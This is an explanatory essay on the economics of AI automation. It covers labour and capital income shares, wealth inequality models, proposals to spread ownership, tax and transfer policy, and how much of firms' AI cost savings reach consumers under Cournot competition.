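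People may keep some tasks because customers want a person to do them. Charles Jones observes that chess is more popular than ever, though a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen. Benjamin Jones doubts that machines will do everything soon, since they would have to master all physical work as well as all thinking. If they did, he expects goods would be very cheap and people might even live better, but nearly all income would go to the machines' owners.

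Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of their simulation that differ only in what happens to the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100%. If people always keep 3% of tasks, labour's share rises to 100%, but growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If automation approaches 100% without ever reaching it, capital's share stays near 37%. All three versions look almost the same for the first 75 years, so a long period of healthy wages would not show which outcome would follow.

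Autor and Thompson (2026) consider a similar divide in *Beyond Job Displacement*. In one scenario, people move to new kinds of expert work that are hard to imagine today, and the main problem is the transition. In the other, machines make human expertise economically worthless, and democracies have to stay stable without a labour market that gives most adults a good income.

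## The view that the gains go to owners of capital, so ownership must be spread

Few economists dispute that owners of capital would receive nearly all income if machines could do every job more cheaply than people. Economists disagree about how close the economy will come to that point and how much owners will gain along the way.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set off the latest round of this argument with *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The French economist Thomas Piketty had argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than other people and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

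### When more machines no longer help workers

On this account, Piketty was wrong about the past because machines have needed workers. When the rich buy more hammers but there are no more workers to use them, each hammer brings in less and each worker earns more, so saving by the rich holds down their own share of income. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. A robot that can swing the hammer itself removes this limit on the share going to the rich.

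The change comes when the elasticity of substitution passes 1. The table shows an economy that starts with $100 of output, $60 of which goes to workers, and then adds machines while technology and the number of workers stay the same.

| Machines, as a multiple of the start | Labour share, elasticity 0.5 | Labour share, elasticity 2 | Wages, elasticity 2 | Capital income, elasticity 2 | Income per starting unit of machines, elasticity 2 |
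|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | $60 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | 75% | 51% | $70 | $66 | $33 |
| 4 | 86% | 43% | $84 | $112 | $28 |
| 8 | 92% | 35% | $104 | $196 | $24 |
| 16 | 96% | 27% | $132 | $352 | $22 |

If the stock of machines doubles every ten years, the last row is 40 years away. With an elasticity of 0.5, owners would then have sixteen times as many machines but earn $6.40 in total instead of $40. Trammell and Patel compare this to well-owners in a desert who keep digging until water is almost worthless. With an elasticity of 2, earnings per machine also fall, but the number of machines grows faster, so owners' total income rises.

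In this example, wages more than double while workers' share of income falls by more than half. The argument is about shares of income, and Trammell and Patel accept that pay could be very high after full automation. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, notes that Italians earn more than they would if they were alone in the world, although everyone else collects most of the world's income. He also thinks wages could fall to zero.

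Capital income matters for inequality because few people own much capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund and capital received all income, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75. But poorer households hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and better robots do not raise the return on a modest house. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income could reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

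Inequality would keep growing from there if the richest households also saved more and earned higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily buy their shares. Private firms held 19% of US corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8% in 2000.

Trammell has since examined a serious objection to his argument, that customers may still want humans to do some work, such as performing concerts. In his example, machine-made goods can give a consumer up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work can. But once machine-made goods are plentiful enough, doubling their quantity again adds almost no satisfaction, and people spend nearly all their money on human work.

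He still expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Beaches and minerals will stay scarce too, and companies and governments may spend without limit on lawsuits or weapons to beat their rivals. People's time is also scarce, so they may skip a concert if machines offer something far more entertaining. Arts, entertainment and recreation are now 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in the sector are less than 0.6%.

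### How owners can gain before full automation

Owners could take most of the gain much sooner than this. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) shows how this could happen in a model where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, so capital's share rises only when machines take over tasks that people used to do.

In a textbook growth model, owners cannot keep a higher return for long. Households respond to it by saving more, the savings pay for more machines, and the return falls back to where it started. Moll and colleagues change one assumption, which is that fortunes last. In their model each household has a 4.5% chance every year of losing or spending everything it owns, after which it has only its wages. This stands in for failed businesses, spendthrift heirs and people who die without leaving anything. Households must constantly rebuild the capital stock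 out of wages, and they do so only if saving pays well enough:

return to wealth = ρ + p × θ × capital's net share of income

Here ρ is the return households need to delay spending, p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, and θ measures how reluctant people are to move spending between years. Capital's net share is its share after depreciation, the value machines lose each year. With p at 4.5% and θ at 2, a rise of 10 percentage points in capital's net share permanently raises the return by 0.9 points.

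Moll and colleagues then used their model to simulate the effects of the rise in capital's gross share of US income from 34.5% in 1980 to 43% in 2014. They assumed that automating a task cuts its cost by 30%, which raises TFP by 2.5%. In the model, the return to wealth rises from 6.5% to 7.2%. With depreciation of 5%, a firm's yearly cost of using capital rises from 11.5% to 12.2% of the capital's value, an increase of about 6%. The accounting identity for productivity gains implies that this increase uses up nearly all of the 2.5% gain. Average wages are 3% lower by 2020 and 1% lower in the long run, even though output is higher.

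In a fuller version of the model that includes risky and safe assets, wages fall 10% for workers a quarter of the way up the pay scale and rise 7% for those near the top. Total incomes fall 5% to 10% in the bottom half of the distribution and rise 55% for the top 0.1%. If households supplied as much capital as firms wanted at an unchanged return, the same automation would raise incomes at every level by 10% to 18%.

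These results come from a model that isolates automation from everything else that happened after 1980. In the model, automation accounts for only about a tenth of the period's growth in total factor productivity, so other improvements could still have raised wages. Moll and colleagues attribute the entire fall in the labour share to automation, though they acknowledge that higher markups probably contributed. Their strongest evidence from outside the model is their estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980, even as interest rates on government bonds fell.

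### Smaller pay gaps and larger wealth gaps

The automation that Moll and colleagues studied mostly replaced routine work done by people on low and middle pay. AI may replace better-paid work. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), examines what difference that makes in Britain.

The study uses data on 28,588 employees from the Wealth and Assets Survey, which recorded what British households earned and owned between April 2016 and March 2020. It ranks occupations by how far AI can match the abilities each one needs, and counts the top group, which makes up 30% of all hours worked, as exposed. About 60% of workers near the top of the income distribution were in exposed occupations, compared with 15% near the bottom. The high earners also had the most wealth and kept more of it in shares and similar assets.

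Rockall and colleagues then adapted the *Uneven Growth* model to Britain. They didn't know how far AI would raise capital's share of income, so they assumed a rise of 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, the same as for automation between 1980 and 2014. The table shows the results, with the Gini coefficient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
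|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

When AI replaces tasks, the pay gap narrows because high earners lose wages while low earners gain a little. But the highest earners gain more from their investments than they lose in pay. In a scenario where firms adopt much more AI because replacing expensive staff saves more money, output rises by a fifth and the average wage hardly changes.

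The fall in wage inequality nearly disappears if AI makes well-paid workers more productive in the tasks they keep. Wealth inequality rises in every scenario, but all the scenarios make the same assumption about how people save, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The model also assumes that workers cannot change occupation and that AI creates no new kinds of work.

### When returns fall back

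In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital can keep gaining forever. He argues that investors build another machine only if it will earn enough to cover depreciation and a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year. Each new machine lowers what the next can earn, and investment stops growing when the next one would earn too little. Capital's share of income can approach 100% only if human labor becomes worthless in every task, or if new machines always earn enough to justify building them, however many there are.

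The example with an elasticity of 2 shows how demanding this is. Income per starting unit of machines never drops below $16, however many machines are added. If the original machines are worth three years of output, as in *Uneven Growth*, the initial $40 is a return of 13.3% before depreciation, and $16 is 5.3%. If depreciation is 5%, investors need a return of 8% to 10% before depreciation. They would stop adding machines when the stock was about three to nine times its original size, and workers would still receive between 33% and 47% of income. Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel skip over the possibility of an outcome like this, with capital's share at 50%, 60% or even 70%.

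Better robots would earn more, so investment would stop at a higher level, but they would also make last year's robots obsolete. Albrecht considers a 30% yearly loss of value plausible for advanced AI hardware. At that rate, a $1,000 machine must earn about $330 a year, of which $300 replaces lost value and $30 is income for the owner. Capital's gross share of income can therefore rise a lot without making owners much richer.

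Competition removes a different part of owners' income, the profit beyond the normal cost of capital, once rivals buy the same AI. So returns should fall back where rivals can enter, savers will fund new machines without a permanently higher return, and extra machines still need some scarce input. Workers benefit if that input is labour, while the money goes to the owners of land or minerals if those are scarce. In the *Uneven Growth* model, savers hold back, and the lasting rise in returns comes entirely from this slow supply of savings.

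Capital's share of income may not fall even where returns do. In the example with an elasticity of 2, income per machine drops by almost half while capital's total income rises nearly ninefold. Albrecht's argument is a good reason to doubt that workers' share will reach zero, but if that share fell from 60% to 35%, many households would still need another source of income.

### How a stake would pay a household

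Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, worldwide tax on capital. Albrecht objects that if governments tax the return on savings, savers who insist on a certain return will save less, leaving firms with fewer machines and workers with lower wages. Rockall and colleagues simulated a 15% tax on capital, with the revenue paid equally to every household. The tax reduced the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but cut output by 27% and average wages by 12%. The size of the losses depends on how strongly saving and AI adoption respond in their model, but such losses help to explain the appeal of giving people capital instead of taxing its income. Trammell and Patel also want to redistribute capital itself, because ownership brings power as well as income.

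One way to spread ownership is to give every child an investment account. Trammell and Patel suggest a similar policy, a "baby bonus" alongside heavier taxes on large inheritances. Suppose a government puts $1,000 into shares when a child is born, and the shares earn 5% a year after inflation. At age 18 the account would hold about $2,400, which would pay $120 a year if the owner spent only the return. If left untouched until age 65, it would hold about $24,000 and pay $1,200 a year. Replacing a $60,000 wage at the same return would take $1.2 million. To replace a wage, children's accounts would therefore need much larger deposits or a very long time to grow, and they would not help adults who lose work in the next few years.

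Worker share plans can pay out sooner. An employer gives its staff shares, or puts the shares in a trust for them, and they receive dividends on top of their wages. In the $100 example, if owners keep the whole gain and staff hold 10% of the shares, staff receive $1 of the extra $10 of profit but have lost $12 in wages. Staff who lose their jobs need to keep their shares, or the plan will exclude the people AI has hurt most. Nurses in public hospitals get nothing, because their employer has no shares to give. A worker whose pay and savings both depend on one firm can lose both at once.

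A universal fund owns part of many companies and pays everyone an equal dividend, so it spreads the risk and covers people who don't work. If it owned a quarter of all capital in the example with an elasticity of 2, its income would start at $10 out of $100 of output. By the last row it would be $88 out of $484, or 18%, before setting money aside for depreciation. The dividend would grow as income moved from workers to owners, without a legislature having to vote for an increase.

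The fund would still have to acquire its quarter of the economy. If it buys shares at the market price, it pays for the AI profits investors already expect, and it gains only if the shares return more than it cost to raise the money. If companies must give it new shares for free, existing owners lose part of their claim, much as they would under a tax. The fund would also need access to private companies, or it could miss some of the fastest growth. Trammell and Patel propose looser rules on how banks invest deposits, so that small savers can pool their money and earn what large investors earn. They also propose lighter regulation of public companies, so that more firms list their shares.

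People can also sell what they own. A household that spends its stake after wages have collapsed may never be able to rebuild it, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spend their capital. A fund that pays dividends but doesn't let anyone cash in their share has the same effect.

All of these schemes depend on the law continuing to protect ownership. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel assume people, not AI systems, will still own most capital, and that governments will respect property claims of any size. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI could become so powerful and still be subject to property law as people understood it in 2025. The objection is strongest against the extreme scenario of full automation. In the milder scenario, where capital's share rises by 5 or 10 percentage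 points, ordinary property law would probably be enough.

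## The view that taxes and public payments must carry the gains

A 57-year-old clerk who loses her job to software, rents her home and owns no shares has little to gain from higher wages or dividends, and cheaper goods won't cut her rent. But a government can tax the gains from AI wherever they arise and pay her part of them, whether or not she has a job or assets.

Past disruptions support this argument. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, review research on workers who lost their jobs to new technology or foreign competition. Ten years after American telephone exchanges replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working. Places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained the employment, but almost all the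 recovery came from people new to those labour markets.

Existing US programmes would give the clerk only brief help. Unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a lost wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. A federal programme for workers hurt by trade also offered wage insurance to people aged 50 and over, but it excludes anyone who lost a job after June 2022. It paid half the difference between old and new pay for up to two years, so someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $36,000 received $7,000 a year. Free public services, such as preschool or care for older people, could also reach households where no one loses a job. These measures all depend on Congress, whose large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and benefit cuts in 2025 reduced redistribution.

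### What faster growth does to the federal budget

Faster growth should make public payments easier to afford. Dynan and colleagues examined this using projections from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. The CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, with TFP in the nonfarm business sector growing 1.1% a year. That growth rate already includes 0.1 percentage points a year from AI over the next decade. The table shows what happens if AI adds more and Congress does not change taxes or programmes.

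| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Who receives the extra income | Fall in number of workers | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | 175 |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 136 |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | The top fifth | None | 126 |
| Unequal gains and lost jobs | 0.5 points | The top fifth | 2% | About 126 |
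| Gains go to capital | 1 point | Capital owners in the top fifth | 6% | 126 |

Debt still rises from today's level in every scenario, but by much less than the CBO projects. Unequal gains help the budget more than shared ones, because the top fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households.

In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to growth, yet debt ends up no lower because capital income faces a lower tax rate. Dynan and colleagues put that rate at about 15%. They average two estimates, 10% for new investments that only just cover their cost of funding and 28% for other capital income, to get 19%, then subtract an allowance for evasion. If the top fifth received the same amount of extra income but in a normal mix of wages and capital income, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

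Most of the budget improvement comes from lower spending relative to GDP. In the shared-gains scenario, debt is 39 points lower than in the CBO projection. About 30 of those points arise because federal programmes grow more slowly than the economy, and only 2 because revenue grows faster. Social Security pensions, for example, follow prices, so people who have already retired get no share of higher productivity. This is a problem for the public route, because the budget improves largely by leaving retirees and users of public services out of the gain. Congress has tended to keep revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly stable relative to GDP. If it does so again, much of the improvement will disappear.

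None of the scenarios includes new payments. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal basic income (an equal, unconditional payment to everyone) of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending today apart from defence and interest.

### Moving taxes from labour to consumption, and then to capital

The budget scenarios assume an economy that still resembles today's. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider what governments should tax if AI can eventually do almost all valuable work. They divide the transition into two stages.

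| | Taxes on wages | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1: people do little paid work but still consume most output | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Stage 2: AI systems absorb most output themselves | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

In Stage 1, a smaller labour share limits what taxes on wages can raise. Suppose people work ε% more when the share of pay they keep rises by 1%. The most that a tax on wages can then raise, as a share of output, is:

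sL / (1 + ε × sL)

If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, 26% when they receive 30%, and under 10% when they receive 10%. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP. If workers received 30% of income, a tax on wages could only just raise that much, and the rate would have to be 87%.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers this kind of erosion highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to find other jobs. It advises against redesigning the tax system on the assumption that labour income will decline, and has modelled how far labour's share must drop before tax revenue falls. Korinek and Lockwood accept that revenue from wages could rise in dollars even as it shrinks relative to output. Whether that is enough depends on whether public payments should keep up with prices or with the economy.

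Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes in Stage 1 because they apply to all spending, whatever the source of the money. Under a 25% tax on purchases, someone who spends $100 gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. The tax therefore works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. The wealth levy becomes more useful as inequality comes to depend on what people own rather than what they can earn.

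A steady consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged. If the tax takes 20% of spending, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today or $84 worth after a year at 5% interest. A 20% tax on capital income would cut the return to 4%, so over 30 years $100 would grow to $324 instead of $432. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary capital income in Stage 1 only if evasion or other practical problems limit consumption taxes. In that case a small tax on capital income is worth having because it redistributes money while barely distorting saving.

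On its own, a consumption tax would hurt the unemployed clerk, who spends everything she has. Korinek and Lockwood pair it with an equal payment to everyone. Suppose three people buy goods worth $20,000, $40,000 and $180,000 before tax. A 25% tax raises $60,000, or $20,000 each. If their purchases don't change, the first person ends up $15,000 ahead, the second $10,000 ahead and the third $25,000 behind. But a sudden increase in the tax hurts retirees who saved from wages the government had already taxed.

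Stage 2 begins when much of the economy's output no longer reaches human consumers. AI systems might control capital and use it for their own purposes, or a few owners might already consume all they want and reinvest the rest. With few purchases to tax, governments would have to tax capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. Under their simplest assumptions, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, the government takes $4.80. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the rate rises to about 11%.

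The model behind these rates assumes that AI systems reinvest the same share of output whatever the tax, so it is little help in judging whether taxes would discourage reinvestment. It also assumes that a government can collect taxes from AI systems that own most of the economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) warn in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, much as Zvi did, that human property rights might not survive AI that capable.

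Growiec and colleagues also put more weight on capital taxes while people still own the economy. Once AI can do all essential work, they expect physical capital such as chips and robots to become the scarce input and earn nearly all income. They conclude that taxing this income, or sharing ownership of the capital, is the most promising way to reduce inequality permanently. A consumption tax reaches these owners only when they spend, so the choice between a capital tax and a consumption tax depends partly on how much owners save and for how long.

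For the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood doubt that token taxes, which apply to the text or images that AI generates, have a lasting role. If hardware is the scarce input, the share of income going to AI software eventually shrinks towards zero, and the tax raises little revenue. They support token taxes in Stage 1, but only on final consumers, with businesses exempt.

Growiec and colleagues add that a basic income has to grow with the economy. After ten years of 10% annual growth, a fixed payment would fall by about 61% relative to GDP. They suggest linking the payment to capital income, though they expect capital owners to lobby against that.

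### How large a transfer workers would need

Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a September 2026 blog post, describes a calculation of the transfer that would keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Workers start with 60% of GDP, and GDP per person would otherwise grow 2% a year. The transfer, as a share of GDP, is:

60% × (GDP without AI / GDP with AI) − labour share with AI

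The most extreme scenario follows the predictions of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Growth reaches 10% a year and labour's share of GDP falls to 22.9%. If GDP starts at 100, after ten years it is 259 with AI, compared with 122 without it. Workers receive 59.4 of that 259, which is 13.7 less than the 73.1 they would have received without AI. The loss equals 5.3% of GDP in the AI scenario. Owners of capital could make up this loss and still have nearly four times what they would have had without AI.

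The result depends heavily on growth. The table keeps labour's share at 22.9% and changes only the growth rate.

| Annual growth with AI | GDP after ten years, relative to no AI | Labour share that leaves workers no worse off | Transfer needed, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 60% | 37.1% |
| 5% | 1.34 | 45% | 22.0% |
| 9% | 1.94 | 31% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 28% | 5.3% |

The post's pessimistic scenario shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Growth is only 2.1% and labour's share falls to 56.6%. The transfer is still 2.7% of GDP, though AI has created almost no extra output to pay for it. In a third scenario, growth is 4.1% and labour's share is 51.4%, and workers are better off even without a transfer.

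A transfer of 5.3% of GDP would be manageable, but it would only prevent workers as a group from losing income. They would get none of the extra output, even though the economy has more than doubled. Restoring their original 60% share would take a very large transfer, 37.1% of GDP, however fast the economy grows.

The calculation also treats all workers as one group. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models an extreme scenario in which AI makes GDP 32% higher by 2030 and labour's share falls to 45%. By the same formula, the transfer needed is only about 0.5% of GDP. But pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been, pay in other jobs is 34% higher, and nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. The small transfer would be enough only if the government also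 moved money from workers in other jobs, such as electricians, to unemployed office workers.

The difference can be large because, as Jackson and Kanik found, AI lowers the pay of the workers it replaces while raising the pay of those who build it. If AI halved the pay of workers who would otherwise have earned a fifth of GDP, and other workers gained the same amount, workers' total income would be unchanged and the formula would give a transfer of zero. Making up the losses would still take 10% of what GDP would have been without AI.

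The blog post proposes providing part of the compensation by cutting payroll taxes, now about 6% of GDP, and replacing the revenue with a broad consumption tax. But payroll tax revenue shrinks along with labour's share. If that share falls from 60% to 22.9%, the same tax rates raise only about 2.3% of GDP. Abolishing payroll taxes would then cover less than half of the 5.3% and would not help people without a job. Workers would also pay part of the new consumption tax.

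### What a tax on AI capital would pay for

A tax on AI capital could fund public payments, but there is not yet much AI capital to tax. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, estimates that the US stock of AI chips grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, after adjusting for quality and inflation. That is still less than 5% of the value of the country's buildings and other structures.

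The model has low-skill workers, high-skill workers who also receive some capital income, and entrepreneurs who own the firms. The table compares a fall in AI prices with three policies. Each welfare figure is the permanent change in consumption that would be as good or bad for the group as the price fall or policy, allowing for changes in how much its members work.

| | AI price halves, no new policy | High AI tax | AI price halves, high AI tax | AI price halves, $12,000 basic income |
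|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI capital income | 27% | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| Consumption tax | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 28% |
| AI capital | Nearly doubles | −63% | −31% | +1% |
| Output | About +1% | −1.8% | −0.9% | −5.2% |
| Low-skill workers' welfare | +0.2% | +0.4% | +1.1% | +3.7% |
| High-skill workers' welfare | +1.5% | −2.2% | −0.4% | −4.6% |
| Entrepreneurs' welfare | −0.2% | −0.7% | −0.7% | −8.2% |
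| Average welfare | +0.6% | −0.6% | +0.4% | −0.1% |

The 92% rate raises the most revenue. It applies to income after depreciation and is equivalent to about 69% of income before depreciation. But it increases the government's payment to each person by only roughly $300 a year, from 2.9% to 3.4% of the average worker's income, and it cuts the stock of AI capital by almost two-thirds.

Luduvice and Pinheiro find that average welfare rises by 0.4% when the same tax is combined with a halving of AI prices, and by 0.6% when AI prices halve without the tax. The tax makes the total gain smaller but shifts the benefit towards low-skill workers.

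The $12,000 basic income, equal to about a fifth of the average worker's income, has much larger effects. Most of the extra money has to come from the consumption tax, which rises from 6.4% to 28%. Low-skill workers gain far more than under the other policies, high-skill workers and entrepreneurs lose heavily, and the average effect is close to zero. AI capital, which would otherwise have nearly doubled, hardly grows.

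These results apply to an economy in which AI mostly makes skilled workers more productive, as the researchers' estimates suggest it has so far. Taxing AI therefore hurts skilled workers, while AI barely affects low-skill workers. The model is less informative about a future in which AI replaces many office workers. In that case, slowing AI down could protect their pay.

### Taxing AI without stopping investment

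The Cleveland model supports the objection that taxing AI slows the investment that creates the gain. Slower growth also makes compensation more expensive. In the Amodei scenario, if taxes cut growth from 10% to 9% a year and labour's share stayed the same, the transfer needed would rise from 5.3% to 8.0% of GDP.

Korinek and Lockwood separate the normal return on an investment, which is just enough to make it worthwhile, from any profit above that. A tax on the extra profit need not discourage investment. One way to collect it is to let firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. Suppose a company spends $100 on servers and the tax rate is 30%. The deduction saves it $30 in tax, so it has put in $70 of its own money. If the servers bring in $105, the company keeps $73.50 after tax and still earns 5% on its $70. If they bring in $150, it keeps $105 and still earns 50%, while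 the government collects $45 in return for the $30 it gave up.

This works only if the government also shares in the losses, for example by paying refunds to companies that have no profit to deduct the losses from. Otherwise, risky projects become less attractive. Extra profit is also hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. An AI company that succeeds may look very profitable, although its investors would not have funded it without the chance of a return that large.

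Governments can also tax what households buy from AI companies without taxing the chips and software that businesses use. A tax on chatbot subscriptions raises their price to consumers but doesn't make it more expensive to use AI in a factory or a laboratory. Taxes on computing hardware or industrial robots do raise production costs, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save those for Stage 2.

Governments could also wait, since they would lose little revenue while AI capital is small. Dynan and colleagues point out that a consumption tax could still reach large AI profits already earned, if the owners haven't yet spent most of the money. But by then those owners would probably have more political power to resist the tax, and workers who lose their jobs in the meantime would have to rely on the help available now.

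## Whether firms that use AI pass their savings on to customers

Lower prices could help people who lose work to AI long before Congress agrees on a new tax or payment, but only if firms that save money by using AI pass those savings on to customers. In the $100 example, a firm that uses AI saves $10 a unit after paying its AI supplier. Depending on the market, its price could stay the same, fall by a few dollars or even fall by more than $10.

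Economists have a well-developed theory of how much of a cost saving firms pass on to customers, and they have tested it on many earlier changes in cost. The evidence on AI is much weaker, and researchers don't yet agree on whether prices have risen faster or slower in industries that use more of it.

### How the number of competitors matters

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described a simple form of competition between a few firms, and economists still use it. Each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles where customers buy the total. Suppose demand is a straight line:

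P = a − bQ

Here P is the price, Q is the total amount that n firms supply, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how far the price drops for each extra unit. A firm that sells one more unit earns the price minus its marginal cost c. But the extra unit also lowers the price by b on each of the q units the firm already sells. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

P − c = bq

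Adding this up over all the firms, and replacing bQ with a − P, gives the market price:

P = (a + the sum of the firms' marginal costs) / (n + 1)

If all n firms save $1 a unit, the sum of their marginal costs falls by n dollars and the price falls by n/(n + 1) dollars. If only one firm saves $1 a unit, the price falls by 1/(n + 1) dollars. The table applies these formulas to the $10 saving, in markets that all start with a price of $100 and a marginal cost of $85.

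| Number of firms | Price cut if every firm saves $10 | Price cut if one firm saves $10 | Profit per unit of a firm that saves alone (before: $15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| 3 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $22.50 |
| 10 | $9.09 | $0.91 | $24.09 |

When a market has more competitors, customers get a larger share of an industry-wide saving but a smaller share of a saving that only one firm makes. A single adopter among ten firms is too small to move the market price much, so it keeps more than $9 of the $10 it saves on each unit. That profit also pushes its rivals to adopt. In the market with three firms, the lone adopter sells 50% more and its profit before fixed costs more than doubles, while each rival loses 17% of its sales and 31% of its profit.

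When every firm saves, customers in the model gain n/2 times as much as owners, because customers' surplus is bQ²/2 and the firms' combined profit, before fixed costs, is bQ²/n. A monopoly's owners therefore gain twice as much as its customers, while with ten firms, customers gain five times as much as owners.

In most industries, more than one firm has adopted AI, but not all have. If k of the n firms save $10, the price falls by $10 × k/(n + 1). A Census Bureau survey that Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) cite in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* found that about 18% of US businesses used AI in the winter of 2025–26, while the executives' survey by Yotzov and colleagues put the share of firms at 69%. In a market with ten firms, those rates correspond to about two and seven adopters, which would lower the price by $1.82 and $6.36 respectively.

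Households get even less of the saving if the firm sells to another business. Suppose three firms make a component and three others build it into a product for households. If the component makers all save $10, they cut their price by $7.50, and the firms that buy from them cut theirs by 75% of that, or about $5.63.

These results apply to firms that compete by choosing how much to supply. Firms that undercut each other on price can end up having to pass the whole saving on to customers. But most products differ from their rivals, which weakens price competition even where there are many sellers.

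### How the shape of demand matters

A $10 saving on each unit works like a $10 cut in a tax on each unit. Weyl and Fabinger (2013), in *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*, took the principles that economists use to work out who bears a tax in a perfectly competitive market and extended them to markets where firms have pricing power. Pass-through then depends on the shape of demand as well as the number of firms. In Cournot's model, the formula for an industry-wide saving becomes:

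pass-through = n / (n + 1 − E)

E is the percentage by which the demand curve gets flatter when quantity rises by 1%. E is zero for a straight line. The table shows the price cut for two other curve shapes, again starting from a price of $100 and a marginal cost of $85.

| How customers respond to a price cut | One firm | Three firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each $1 cut adds the same number of sales | $5.00 | $7.50 | $9.09 |
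| Each $1 cut raises sales by the same percentage | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Each 1% cut raises sales by the same percentage | $11.76 | $11.76 | $11.76 |

With straight-line demand, customers become less sensitive to price as the price falls, so the firm has a reason to raise its markup and keep part of the saving. In the last row, customers stay equally sensitive, so the firm's best markup remains 1.18 and a cost of $75 leads to a price of $88.24. A monopoly can therefore pass on more than it saves on each unit, because it makes up for the lower profit per unit by selling more.

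At the other extreme, suppose a monopoly's customers would each pay at most $100 and nobody else would buy the product at any price above cost. A lower price would attract no new customers, so the firm would keep the entire $10 saving.

Pass-through is hard to predict from market power alone because it also depends on the shape of demand. Two industries with the same number of firms and the same markup can pass on very different shares of the same saving, and the shape of demand is difficult to measure at prices firms have not yet tried.

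### Savings that do not change marginal cost

The formulas apply only to marginal cost. Suppose the firm sells 12,000 units a year and AI saves it $120,000 in its accounts department. This is also $10 a unit, but supplying one more unit still costs $85. The most profitable price therefore doesn't change, and the owners keep all $120,000.

Many uses of AI may reduce a firm's fixed costs rather than the cost of each sale. An insurer that uses AI to prepare its annual report saves the same amount however many policies it sells, whereas using AI to handle claims lowers the cost of every policy. Even the wages of claims staff can behave like a fixed cost for a while if the insurer keeps people on salary and reduces their number only by hiring less. Some prices follow total cost, including fixed costs, more directly, such as regulated utility bills and government contracts that pay a firm's costs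 plus a fee.

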